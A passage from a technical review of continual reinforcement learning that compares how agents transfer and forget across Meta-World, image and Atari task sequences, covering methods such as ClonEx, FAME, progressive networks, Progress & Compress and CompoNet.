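Results on the Easy sequence weaken Ahn and colleagues' case against loss of plasticity as the explanation. Neighbouring tasks in that sequence had not harmed each other in pairs, yet PPO lost 38 points over the whole sequence. Adding InFeR, a remedy for lost plasticity, to ClonEx cut the loss from 43 points to 8. A problem that builds up over many tasks seems to explain these results better than conflict between neighbours, unless the researchers chose the harmless pairs using SAC alone, since those pairs might still conflict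 under PPO. On the Hard sequence with SAC, InFeR made almost no difference, so both kinds of harm probably occur.

Reset and Distill's success doesn't settle the question, because fresh weights fix both problems. But a further experiment on the three-task sequence shows that old knowledge can hinder a learner even when its weights are fresh. An earlier method, Progress & Compress, also trains a new learner and then compresses it into a permanent network, but it feeds features from the permanent network into the learner through a small connecting layer. With SAC, the learner struggled with push-wall even after Ahn and colleagues reset both it and the connecting layer. It succeeded only when they reset it and removed the connection. This suggests that in modular designs that link each new module to older ones, the links themselves can hinder learning.

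The method learns every task from scratch, so it can't benefit from related ones, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs extra practice in the simulator to record a million states, because reusing SAC's own stored experience sometimes made the permanent policy worse. Smaller recordings lowered the final success rate, but cutting the permanent memory from 10,000 records per task to 1,000 made no noticeable difference.

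A single policy that imitates many experts can also perform worse than they do. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), separate policies for 25 Meta-World tasks averaged 81.6% success. A jointly trained policy reached 76.5%, and a policy that learned from the separate ones in stages, five at a time, reached 68.6%. Sharing one network therefore lowered success by about 5 percentage points, and learning the tasks in sequence lowered it by about 8 more.

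### What to carry over: actor, critic or exploration

The *Continual World* benchmark has a sequence of ten Meta-World tasks in a fixed order, with a million steps on each, and a longer sequence that runs through the same ten tasks twice. Its central goal is forward transfer, measured by the area between learning curves. *Continual World* found that existing methods had difficulty beating simple baselines on this measure.

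In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of a SAC agent carry useful knowledge. They ran all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, including each task followed by itself. For the second task, they kept one part of the trained agent and replaced the rest with fresh weights. SAC normally begins a task by gathering data with 10,000 random steps. In some runs the old policy gathered these data instead, and the table lists this as exploration. A pair counts as helped or harmed if a 90% confidence interval excludes zero.

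| Part carried over to the second task | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, with a new head | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Actor, with its old head | 0.12 | 37 | 1 |
| Critic, with a new head | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Critic, with its old head | 0.15 | 41 | 19 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Actor and critic with new heads, and exploration | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Critic with its body frozen and only the head trained | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

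The critic contained the most useful knowledge, and the gains from the three parts were additive. Among the parts that could keep learning, the critic's old head caused most of the harm, which makes sense because it holds estimates of the previous task's rewards. But the actor did slightly better with its old head.

Freezing the critic's body harmed every pair, including a task followed by itself. The score can reach −1.29 because the formula divides the change in average success by the gap between the baseline and 100%. If a fresh agent averages 60% success over its run and a carried-over agent averages 0%, the score is −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5. In image classification, people often reuse a network by training a new head on its frozen features. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that this fails here because the frozen critic makes large errors in its value estimates, and the actor learns from that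 critic. A frozen module that perfectly preserves an old robot skill may therefore be a bad starting point for learning another.

The ClonEx-SAC method uses imitation to protect the actor from forgetting, leaves the critic free to change, and explores with the most successful old policy at the start of each task. On the full benchmark, it reached 87% final success, compared with 80% for PackNet, the previous best method, which reserves some of a network's weights for each task. Forward transfer rose from 0.18 to 0.54.

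ClonEx transferred well on Continual World but badly on Ahn and colleagues' Hard sequence. Continual World's task list, reproduced in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning*, includes push-wall but no sweeping task, while the Hard sequence has two sweeping tasks and was designed to cause harmful transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues also used deeper networks, with four hidden layers instead of two. The difference in scoring can't fully explain the gap, because Sun and colleagues used the area score on three randomly chosen sequences of ten Meta-World tasks and found that fine-tuned SAC agents scored −0.265 against agents trained from scratch.

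### The same state, different actions

Two tasks may also demand different actions in the same state, a problem that Samuel Kessler and colleagues drew attention to in 2021. In window-open and window-close, for example, the handle may be halfway along its track in both tasks, and the arm must push it in opposite directions. *To Retain or to Adapt?* describes a version of Meta-World that hides the goal position from the agent, so the agent may not be able to tell from its observations which way to push. A policy with one head and no task label then faces the contradictory case of the two-weight model.

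Separate heads or a task label avoid the conflict. Wołczyk and colleagues gave each task its own head by default, and the joint agent in *To Retain or to Adapt?* receives a task label as ten extra inputs.

Graham studied this conflict without a neural network. An agent looked for short routes to a goal on a graph, using a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so a new task can damage an old one only by changing entries that both tasks use. Forgetting varied widely between trials, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own. Similar tasks may share more states but require the same actions in them, so the number of shared states doesn't predict the damage by itself.

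Contradictory actions explain forgetting better than they explain the failure to learn push-wall. An agent that is allowed to forget sweep-into doesn't have to satisfy both tasks, so the conflict alone wouldn't stop it from learning push-wall.

### Choosing a starting point for each task

For each new task, Sun and colleagues' method, FAME, chooses between resetting the network, which gives up any chance of transfer, and fine-tuning it, which risks negative transfer. It keeps the latest task's network and a second network that combines the skills from all tasks so far. Before training on a new robot task, it tries the latest network, the combined network and a randomly initialized one for ten attempts each, then continues from whichever earns the most reward. After training, it merges the new skill into the combined network by imitation.

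In Sun and colleagues' tests on the three Meta-World sequences, two versions of FAME ended with average success rates of 73% and 77%, compared with 49% for PackNet and 4% for fine-tuning. FAME's forward transfer was 0.02 and 0.00, so both versions avoided the harm of fine-tuning but learned new tasks no faster than networks trained from scratch. PackNet's forward transfer was −0.19, perhaps because each task leaves fewer free weights for the next.

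On simple video games that sometimes returned later in the sequence, FAME chose the consolidated network 95% of the time for a game it had already learned, and more often chose random weights for an unfamiliar one. But the trial attempts measure only what a network can do before training, and a network that gets more reward at first can still learn worse later. Reuse also helped when the tasks were close variants. On ten modes of the Atari game Space Invaders, plain fine-tuning scored 0.65 on forward transfer, about the same as FAME's 0.63.

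Another approach is to give the agent more varied practice before the switch. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent carries and combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. They separately varied the number of maps, object sets and recipe structures. With more variety of any kind, agents started an unseen set of tasks closer to the success rate they had reached on the previous set. Only more varied recipe structures also improved their later performance on the old tasks.

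In a second simulation, the agent moves objects by bumping into them. When it practiced on 1,000 object assignments instead of one, the drop at the switch shrank from about 95 points to 50, and forgetting fell from about 80 points to almost nothing. Like the transfer score in the plant experiment, these scores compare the agent's success before and after the switch, not its success against that of an agent trained from scratch.

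A little variety helped agents learn new sets of tasks over a sequence of ten sets, but a lot hindered them. Their success on new tasks levelled off while their success on old tasks kept rising, even without further practice on the old ones. Seth and colleagues found the same pattern with larger networks, several continual learning algorithms and a separate physics simulation.

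## Keeping past knowledge or starting afresh: image streams and factory machines

Sun and colleagues' robot method tries several starting networks before each task and continues from the best one. The theory in *To Retain or to Adapt?* uses how much the tasks conflict and how long each one lasts to predict which kind of start will do better.

The theory compares two learners at opposite extremes. The joint learner keeps its weights from one task to the next and trains on a mixture of every task so far, which amounts to replay with an unlimited memory. The reset learner starts each task from new random weights and sees only that task's data. Both make the same number of weight updates with the same batch size. The comparison doesn't count the storage needed for old data, but using that data still reduces the joint learner's training on the new task, because every old example in a batch takes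 the place of a new one.

### Scoring a learner while it learns

The experiments use average lifelong error, a measure that Kumar and colleagues formalised in 2025. It averages the error on the current task over every step of the learner's lifetime. Mistakes just after a switch count as much as mistakes at the end of a task, so slow learning raises the average even if the learner eventually does well on the task. Performance on an old task doesn't count unless the task comes back.

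For each task,

transfer efficiency = average error of the reset learner − average error of the joint learner

A positive transfer efficiency means the joint learner did better. Like the *Continual World* score, it compares whole learning curves, not just final accuracies. The joint learner also has the old data, which most continual learners lack, so transfer efficiency measures the combined effect of the old weights and the old data.

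### Instability and transient error

Suppose that each learner would settle at a steady error if the task lasted long enough. Its average error over the task is then the settled error plus the average amount by which its error exceeded that level along the way. The excess is the transient error, the cost of learning the task. The gap between the two settled errors is the instability:

instability = settled error of the joint learner − settled error of the reset learner

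Instability is the lasting cost of compromise, since the joint learner has to fit the old tasks as well as the current one. Subtracting one learner's average error from the other's gives

transfer efficiency = (transient error of the reset learner − transient error of the joint learner) − instability

The two-weight model shows how the terms can combine. In the matching version, the joint learner avoids the reset learner's transient error. In the compatible version, the joint learner starts task B with a higher loss than the reset learner and does worse until it catches up. Instability is zero in both versions. In the contradictory version, instability is 0.5, and the joint learner settles at a compromise while the reset learner reaches zero loss.

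### The critical task duration

Transient error is an average over the task, so it shrinks as the task gets longer. Let N be the number of steps in the task, and add up each learner's excess error over all of them. If the totals level off, then

transfer efficiency = (total excess of the reset learner − total excess of the joint learner) / N − instability

Instability does not depend on N. If it is positive, the joint learner's head start eventually stops making up for it. Setting transfer efficiency to zero gives the critical task duration:

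critical task duration = (total excess of the reset learner − total excess of the joint learner) / instability

As an invented example, suppose the excess errors add up to 60 for the reset learner and 10 for the joint learner, and the instability is 0.05. The difference in excess error is 50, so the critical duration is 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 steps. With 500 steps per task, transfer efficiency is 50 / 500 − 0.05 = +0.05, and the joint learner does better than the reset learner. With 2,000 steps, it is 50 / 2,000 − 0.05 = −0.025, and the joint learner does worse. Halving the instability would double the critical duration.

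The proof that such a threshold exists assumes only that the total excess grows more slowly than the task length, which is true for learners that converge. If instability is zero or negative, there is no threshold, and the joint learner's advantage fades but does not reverse.

### Tasks that drift

How much the tasks conflict depends on how far apart their solutions are. *To Retain or to Adapt?* calculates this exactly for linear models when the solutions follow a random walk, meaning that each task's best weights equal the previous task's best weights plus a random step. After many tasks, the latest solution's squared distance from the starting point is on average about three times its squared distance from the average of all solutions so far. The joint learner moves toward that average, so it begins each task much closer to the solution than the reset learner, which returns to the starting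 point. But the joint learner then barely moves during the task, while the reset learner closes the gap.

Larger random steps increase both distances in the same proportion, so after many tasks the critical duration doesn't depend on the size of the drift. It does depend on the learning rate, and slower learning favours the joint learner. In simulations, the joint learner won under a narrower range of conditions as the number of tasks grew from 10 to 500.

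Training itself also causes instability. Examples from different tasks pull the weights in different directions, so the weights fluctuate around a compromise between the tasks, especially with a high learning rate or small batches.

Instability also depends on how the network is set up. The researchers trained a three-layer linear network in the lazy and rich regimes that Holton and colleagues had compared. Both versions could represent the same functions, but instability was several orders of magnitude higher in the lazy one. Lazy training had reduced forgetting in the plant experiment, so a setting that protects old tasks can still make joint training worse for the current task.

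### Three task streams

The researchers then compared the learners on three streams that differ in how abruptly the tasks change. CLEAR contains photographs from 2004 to 2014 in 100 classes, split into ten tasks in date order. The classes stay the same while the photographs gradually change in appearance.

The second stream, MD5, joins five unrelated image collections of cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets, each cut to 30 classes. All five tasks share one head with 30 outputs, so the same output can stand for a car model in one task and an aircraft in the next. The third is the set of ten Meta-World robot tasks described earlier, which the joint agent trained on in order from easy to hard. Both learners used a standard ResNet-18 network for the images and SAC for the robot arm.

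The scores are accuracy or success rate on the current task, averaged over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stream | Reset learner | Joint learner | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR (slowly changing photographs) | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 (five unrelated image sets) | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| Ten robot tasks | 0.514 ± 0.318 | 0.274 ± 0.353 | −0.240 ± 0.03 |

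Past experience helped a lot where the task barely changed and hurt where it changed sharply. The spread across the robot tasks is wider than the gap between the two learners, although the uncertainty of that gap is small. The tasks vary greatly in difficulty. The reset agent easily learned to close a drawer, but within its budget it never learned to insert a peg or to pick up and place an object.

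At convergence, the measured instability on the robot tasks was 0.252, which accounts for the whole loss of 0.240. On the five image sets it was 0.017, less than half of the loss of 0.040. If the two measurements are comparable, the joint learner must also have had the larger transient error, so training on cars and aircraft gave it no head start on dishes or pets. The critical duration would then not be a useful threshold, because a joint learner with no head start loses at any task length. The researchers say only that the threshold for these streams lies below the shortest duration they tested.

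Part of the robot result may come from dividing a fixed budget across tasks. The joint agent collected 100,000 steps of experience per training round and the reset agent 20,000, which the researchers argue should have favoured the joint agent. But the joint agent spread its steps over all the tasks it had met, so from the sixth task on it gathered less experience of the current task than the reset agent did. The current task's share of each training batch also fell with every new task. A joint agent with more updates per round might have lost less, but the two agents would then no longer have used equal compute. In the earlier test on 25 Meta-World tasks, a jointly trained policy ended only about 5 points below separate ones.

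### Longer tasks on the slowly changing photographs

The researchers also lengthened the CLEAR tasks from 3,000 to 12,000 training steps and measured each part of the decomposition.

| Steps per task | Reset learner | Joint learner | Transfer efficiency | Transient error, reset | Transient error, joint | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.079 | −0.066 |
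| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 | 0.195 | 0.063 | −0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.057 | −0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.10 | 0.148 | 0.054 | −0.0006 |

At 3,000 steps the parts give 0.227 − 0.079 + 0.066 = 0.214, against a measured advantage of 0.216. About two thirds of the advantage came from faster learning and the rest from a lower error at the end of each task. (In the last row, the two accuracies differ by 0.091, slightly less than the 0.10 in the paper.)

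In the linear theory, joint training can never settle at a lower error than training on the current task alone, so instability should not be negative. The estimate came out negative because the reset learner's test error was still falling at the end of every task, at all four durations, and the measurement therefore overstated the error it would eventually reach. As the tasks got longer, the estimate rose to practically zero. A joint learner with zero instability should gradually lose its advantage over the reset learner but never do worse.

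The advantage shrank more slowly than the researchers say. They describe a decline in proportion to 1/N, which would cut the advantage from 0.216 to about 0.054 when the tasks become four times as long, but the measured advantage was still 0.09 to 0.10. A 1/N decline requires the total excess error to level off, but the reset learner's total grew from about 680 to about 1,780. One likely reason is that the training schedule lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole of each task, so longer tasks had a longer early phase of large, noisy steps.

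### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

To vary instability on its own, the researchers altered the CIFAR-10 photographs or their labels. In one version, they shuffled the pixels in each task within a central square of 16, 24 or 32 pixels a side (32 covers the whole image) and kept the labels the same. In the other, they kept the photographs the same but changed 10%, 30% or 50% of the training labels to a wrong class. The test labels were always correct. Each stream had ten tasks.

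Stronger alterations lowered transfer efficiency by about the same amount at every task length, as the decomposition predicts for an effect that doesn't depend on N. Shuffling the labels did much more lasting harm than shuffling the pixels. Measured instability was 0.001 with every pixel shuffled, compared with 0.014, 0.047 and 0.137 for the three levels of label shuffling. A network can learn several pixel arrangements together, much as one set of weights could solve the compatible task, but it can't give the same photograph two different labels. Hiratani found the same contrast on handwritten digits.

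A second estimate of instability, which takes less compute, tests a network trained on one task on the other tasks. It ranked pixel and label shuffling in the opposite order, at 0.30 for fully shuffled pixels and less than 0.01 at every level of label shuffling. The researchers nevertheless treat the two estimates as agreeing on the order of the benchmarks. A network trained on one pixel arrangement performs very poorly on another, but that is little evidence of whether a single network could learn both. To decide whether tasks can share weights, an engineer would have to train a network on them together.

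### Harm that runs one way

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one robot agent on two of the ten Meta-World tasks at once and compared it with an agent trained on a single task. They did this for every pair and calculated, for each task,

relative harm = (success alone − success with the partner task) / success alone

The harm often ran in one direction only, and in many pairs one task gained from a partner that it harmed. Closing a drawer and inserting a peg improved with almost any partner, while pushing, picking up and placing, and pressing a button from above got worse with most. The figure for the peg task deserves some caution because agents trained on that task alone rarely succeeded, and dividing by a number close to zero turns a small change into a large percentage.

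Ahn and colleagues' two-task failures came from training in sequence, with no access to the earlier task's data. Here, training on both tasks began together from random weights, so neither task started with a policy left over from the other. One task can therefore harm the other, without being harmed in return, even when neither is trained first.

The researchers suggest using the asymmetry to choose the order of the tasks. If task 1 suffers from training with task 2 but task 2 gains from it, the agent can learn task 1 alone first and then add task 2. The average error over the two periods could then fall below that of two separate agents. But this works partly because the score excludes task 1 once task 2 begins, so any harm that joint training then does to task 1 doesn't raise the average error.

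### A memory of limited length

A learner can train on only the most recent W tasks. *To Retain or to Adapt?* calls this the window algorithm. It is sequential fine-tuning when W = 1 and the joint learner when W is unlimited.

For tasks that drift as a random walk, a longer window has a cost and a benefit:

cost of a window of W tasks = a × W + b / W

The first term is the penalty for compromising between tasks, which grows as the window includes tasks further from the current one. The second is the penalty for having to catch up after each switch, which shrinks as W grows because one new task moves the average of a long window only slightly. The total is lowest at W = √(b/a). Longer tasks leave more time to catch up, which makes b smaller and the best window shorter. In the simulations, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at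 1,000.

The best strategy also depends on the pattern of drift. If the task solutions stay within a fixed region, the learner should keep everything. If they move steadily in one direction, it should train only on the current task. For the random walk, a window of intermediate length is best. With its length set by the formula, this window matched or beat both the joint and the reset learner at every simulated task duration.

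They tested this only on simulated linear tasks with a known rate of drift. A real learner would have to estimate the drift while learning, and a window tuned to one rate would be wrong if the rate changed. The image and robot experiments also left out plain fine-tuning, so their results can't be used to separate the value of the old weights from the value of the old data.

### What the score leaves out

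Forgetting a task raises average lifelong error only if the task returns. None of the three streams repeats a task, so a learner could forget each one completely as soon as it ended without hurting its score. The reset learner does this. After the last robot task it can no longer close a drawer, yet its score is almost twice the joint learner's.

The researchers accept much of this. They argue that a learner with limited computing should keep only what helps it predict the future, and that their measure rewards memory in proportion to how useful it is. They also say that their conclusions hold only for performance on the current task, and that joint training remains the right standard where memory matters for its own sake. Still other methods might do best on robustness or worst-case performance. The researchers prove that keeping everything is not always the best choice, which is a weaker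 claim than saying that it does harm.

Saving the reset networks would partly answer the objection. In the robot test, the reset learner was in effect ten agents trained one at a time. Anyone who stored all ten sets of weights and knew which task was coming up would keep the higher score and forget nothing. On the slowly changing photographs, this would be a poor choice, because the separate networks would take more storage and, after 3,000 steps per task, would have learned less well than the shared one.

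### Maintenance at Bosch

When a factory adds a new version of a product, its machines keep making the earlier ones, so a model that forgets the earlier versions immediately starts making costly mistakes. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings from a machine to estimate when it will need service. Every new product configuration changes these readings, so the problem is domain-incremental.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The baselines included fine-tuning, a separate model for each configuration, online learning, and methods for adapting a model to new kinds of data. The continual methods predicted better than these baselines and cut indicators related to maintenance cost by more than 40%.

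Two models that are wrong equally often can cost a factory very different amounts, because servicing a machine too early wastes working life in its parts, while servicing it too late risks a breakdown or faulty products. Feuerriegel combined the continual methods with robust optimization, a set of techniques for choosing actions that still work well if the forecasts behind them are somewhat off. The 40% cost reduction therefore reflects the maintenance decisions as well as the predictions. It is also the gain over the baselines in general, not just over separate models.

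Joint training on all past data is often impractical at this scale because the machines produce too much data to keep. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) also cites data governance and the limits of company systems. Its method, ReCL, recovers old training data from the network itself. Gradient descent tends to push a classifier toward weights that keep the class boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Those examples leave traces in the weights, and ReCL uses the traces to reconstruct approximate versions of the examples, which it mixes into the training on new data.

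Janetzky and colleagues found large gains on three public image datasets, a public industrial dataset and data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. The method needs no stored examples because it recovers them from the network's weights. If governance rules prevent a company from keeping its data, recovering examples this way may break the same rules.

The Bosch study's result against separate models is more surprising than its result against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was likely to do badly because it lets the model forget configurations that are still in production. Separate models, one per configuration, can't forget anything, so by the identity from the accuracy table, a shared model of the same kind beats them only if the configurations help each other more than they interfere.

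The setting makes that plausible. Different versions of a product probably wear out the machines in similar ways, which would keep instability low, as on the slowly changing photographs. A new configuration also starts with little data, so a separate model would have a large transient error just when the factory needs its first predictions. Feuerriegel's comparison does not by itself show which of these two factors mattered more.

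If the configurations conflict even slightly, the theory of critical task duration predicts that the shared model's advantage will shrink for the configurations that stay in production longest. A separate model trained on years of data from one configuration could eventually outperform the shared model, but a model for a new configuration would still do better by starting from what was learned on the others.

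## One network per game, with links between every pair: progressive networks

Training a separate model for each task prevents forgetting, but each model has to learn from scratch. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid forgetting while still reusing old knowledge. They gave each task its own network, froze it after training, and connected it to every later network. This was the first well-known design whose structure rules out forgetting.

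### How a new column uses the old ones

Rusu and colleagues call each network a column. Column 1 is an ordinary network that trains on task 1. When task 2 begins, the weights of column 1 stop changing and column 2 starts training from random weights. Each of its layers receives the output of the layer below and, through side connections, the output of the same lower layer in every earlier column. For layer i of column k,

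h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) h(i−1, j) )

h(i, k) is the list of activities in that layer, and W(i, k) is the matrix of the column's own weights. U(i, k, j) is the matrix of side connections from earlier column j, and the sum runs over all the earlier columns, from j = 1 to k − 1. The function f turns negative sums into zero. Training on task k changes only the W and U matrices of column k. If every U were zero, the column would be an ordinary separate network, so it can in principle ignore the old features.

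In their experiments Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain side connections with small networks that they call adapters. Each one scales the activities of the earlier columns by a learned factor and compresses them before they enter the new layer. (The adapters that engineers now attach to language models are different, since they add a few weights to a single frozen network.)

### The cost of linking every pair

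T tasks need T columns. Column k has a set of side connections from each of the k − 1 earlier columns, so there are T(T−1)/2 sets, one for each pair of tasks. If the columns are equally wide and the side connections are plain, each U matrix has the same shape as the matching W matrix, so a set of side connections has about as many parameters as a column. The sizes below are in multiples of one full-width column.

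| Tasks | Columns | Sets of side connections | Total size | Total with half-width columns | Total with 90% of side connections pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 1,263 | 595 |

Halving the width cuts each matrix between hidden layers to a quarter of its size, because it has half as many inputs and half as many outputs. Pruning 90% of the side connections saves more than halving the width once there are many tasks. The side connections still grow quadratically with the number of tasks in both cases, and only a limit on the links per column can change that. If each new column kept links to at most three earlier ones, 100 tasks would need 294 sets of side connections instead of 4,950, but the method would need a way to choose which three to keep.

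Rusu and colleagues found signs that heavy pruning might work, but they did not try it. As they added columns, the network depended on a smaller share of the old features, and the newest column's own features mattered less.

Running the network also takes more computation as columns are added. Column 100 uses the activities of all 99 earlier columns, so using the newest skill means computing all 100 columns, while the oldest skill still requires only one.

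Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, trained a progressive network on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, one alphabet per task. It had 108 million weights, 19 times the 5.7 million in 50 separate networks, and was slightly less accurate (86.5% compared with 88.3%), so the links did not help on this problem.

### Games and mazes

Rusu and colleagues tested the design on three sets of games, using an actor-critic method. The first set was versions of Pong with altered pictures, such as flipped, zoomed or noisy ones. The second used three Atari games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) as earlier tasks and 12 others as new ones. The third was Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes in which the agent collects good items and avoids bad ones.

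The transfer score is the area under the learning curve on the new game, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on that game. A score above 100 means earlier training helped. Each score is the average of the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so it reflects a well-tuned learner.

| Learner | Pong variants, mean / median | Atari, mean / median | Labyrinth, mean / median |
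|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Pretrained, only the output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Pretrained, all layers retrained | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the earlier one random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
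| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

Training only a new output layer on top of frozen features worked badly on Atari, so a new game usually needs new features too. Adding a frozen column of random weights raised the mean score to 134 on Pong and 185 on Labyrinth, so some of the gain from progressive networks on those two sets comes from the extra units.

On Atari, progressive networks with two columns did no better on average than ordinary fine-tuning. Rusu and colleagues say that progressive networks convincingly outperform fine-tuning once they have more columns, but the advantage is only 7 or 8 points in the mean and 1 to 6 in the median. The bigger difference is that a progressive network can still play its old game, which fine-tuning overwrites. On Labyrinth, the mean of 491 comes from a few very large gains, since the median is only 115.

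Progressive networks had positive transfer on eight of the 12 new Atari games, compared with five for fine-tuning. On two of the 12, they learned worse than a column trained from scratch, although training had not changed any of the old weights.

### Which layers the new column reused

To find out what the network reused, Rusu and colleagues calculated how strongly the final policy responded to small changes in each layer of each column. On the Pong variants, they checked this by adding noise to one layer at a time and finding the noise level that halved the game score. The two methods gave very similar results.

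When the new game was horizontally flipped Pong, the network reused the old column's visual features but largely relearned the layer above them, because the ball and paddle were in new places. For zoomed Pong, it reused only the lowest visual layer. A network trained on ordinary Pong had to learn some new low-level visual features for the noisy version, but one trained on the noisy version could reuse all its visual features for ordinary Pong.

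On Atari, transfer was worst when the new column relied completely on the old visual layers and best when it added new features to the old ones. Across 72 three-column networks, transfer was highest when the network used a mix of old and new features, without relying heavily on either.

Rusu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the harm. Training may settle quickly on a poor solution built from the old features, or those features may support a policy that earns some reward, so the agent never explores far enough to find a better one. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two.

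### Why freezing protects only the old tasks

Column j receives no input from later columns and its weights are frozen, so its outputs on task j stay the same. But the old features feed into the new column from the first training step and can interfere with its learning.

In a small example, module A has learned the weights (1, 0), so its output is x₁. The correct output on task B is x₂, but the only training example for that task has input (1, 1) and target 1. A separate module trained on it from zero weights ends at (0.5, 0.5). On the new input (0, 1), this module outputs 0.5 instead of 1, for a loss of 0.125.

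A linked module has A's output as a third input, which is also 1 on the training example. Gradient descent gives each of the three inputs a weight of one third. On (0, 1), the linked module outputs 0.33, for a loss of 0.22. The link makes x₁ count twice, which hurts task B but leaves task A unchanged. A second example of B, with input (1, 0) and target 0, would remove the harm.

An agent that gathers its own examples by playing may never encounter one that would correct the mistake. In *Modular Continual Learning in a Unified Visual Environment*, Feigelis, Sheffer and Yamins (2017) make the related point that modules solve forgetting but leave the hard question of how new modules can learn effectively. Their system puts small task modules on top of a fixed visual network and uses a lightweight controller to decide how much a new module draws on old ones.

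### Two columns for any number of tasks

Schwarz and colleagues kept the idea of a new column with side connections but used only two columns in total. The knowledge base holds all the old skills, and the active column learns the current task. The method alternates between two phases:

1. **Progress.** The knowledge base is frozen. The active column trains freely on the new task, with side connections from the knowledge base.
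2. **Compress.** The active column is frozen. The knowledge base learns to imitate its answers, while a form of elastic weight consolidation protects the old skills.

The elastic weight consolidation of Kirkpatrick and colleagues stores a separate penalty for each old task. Schwarz and colleagues keep one running total instead:

new total importance = γ × old total importance + importance for the latest task

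Because γ is slightly below 1, old tasks gradually lose their protection, which frees weights for new tasks. With γ = 0.99, the value used for the alphabets, the first of 50 tasks keeps about 61% of its original protection by the end.

On Atari, the active column learned new games better than separate networks did when Schwarz and colleagues reset it to random weights before each game. After five earlier games, it reached 128% of a separate network's score with the reset and 101% without it. Fine-tuning reached 98%. A single network trained with elastic weight consolidation reached only 54%, another case where protecting earlier learning made a new game harder to learn.

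These scores come from the active column before compression. The alphabets show what the knowledge base retains.

| Learner | Accuracy after one pass through the 50 alphabets (%) | After five passes (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 88.3 | – | 5.68 |
| Progressive network | 86.5 | – | 108 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Running-total penalty on a single network | 70.0 | 79.2 | 0.45 |
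| Fine-tuning | 26.2 | 60.7 | 0.22 |

Progress & Compress uses more than 160 times fewer weights than a progressive network, but it loses the guarantee against forgetting. After one pass, it was 18 points behind separate networks and barely ahead of a network trained with the same penalty but no second column. It also doesn't prevent forward harm, which occurred on push-wall in the robot-arm experiments.

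### Linking the answers instead of the layers

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, kept one frozen module per task, but in their design, CompoNet, a new module receives only the current state and the final outputs of the earlier policies, such as their probabilities for each action. An attention mechanism combines these outputs into a tentative answer by averaging them with weights that depend on the state. A second attention mechanism collects information for a small internal network, which adds a correction to that answer. The correction can be zero if an old policy already solves the task, and the internal network can override the old policies if none of them helps.

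Each module's attention matrices can handle any number of earlier policies, so every module has the same number of weights and the total grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Each module still needs the outputs of all the earlier ones, so the theoretical amount of computation needed to choose an action grows with the square of the number of tasks. In tests with up to 300 modules, the measured time grew much more slowly than for progressive networks.

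Malagón and colleagues compared the methods on the 20-task robot sequence from *Continual World* and on the playing modes of two Atari games, Space Invaders and Freeway. Each cell gives final success, from 0 to 1, followed by forward transfer, measured as the area between learning curves.

| Method | Robot tasks | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with a copy saved after each task | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.99 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
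| Progressive networks | 0.41 / −0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| PackNet | 0.24 / −0.67 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.80 |

The saved copies are a useful comparison because they can't forget either and also grow in proportion to T, but have no links. They did as well as CompoNet on Space Invaders, where the modes are close variants of one game. CompoNet was clearly better on Freeway, which gives a reward only when a chicken has crossed the whole road. A new agent rarely gets that far by chance, so an old policy that can already cross is especially valuable. Part of CompoNet's gain on both games may come from copying, because each new module's image-processing layers start from the previous module's weights.

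On the robot tasks, CompoNet avoided the harm of fine-tuning but gained almost nothing over training from scratch. Malagón and colleagues also gave a new module five old policies that acted at random, and it learned as well as a network trained from scratch, which shows that it can ignore useless policies. Policies trained on conflicting tasks are a harder test because their outputs are consistent but wrong for the new task, and the robot sequence contains many such pairs of tasks.

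### Merging old modules

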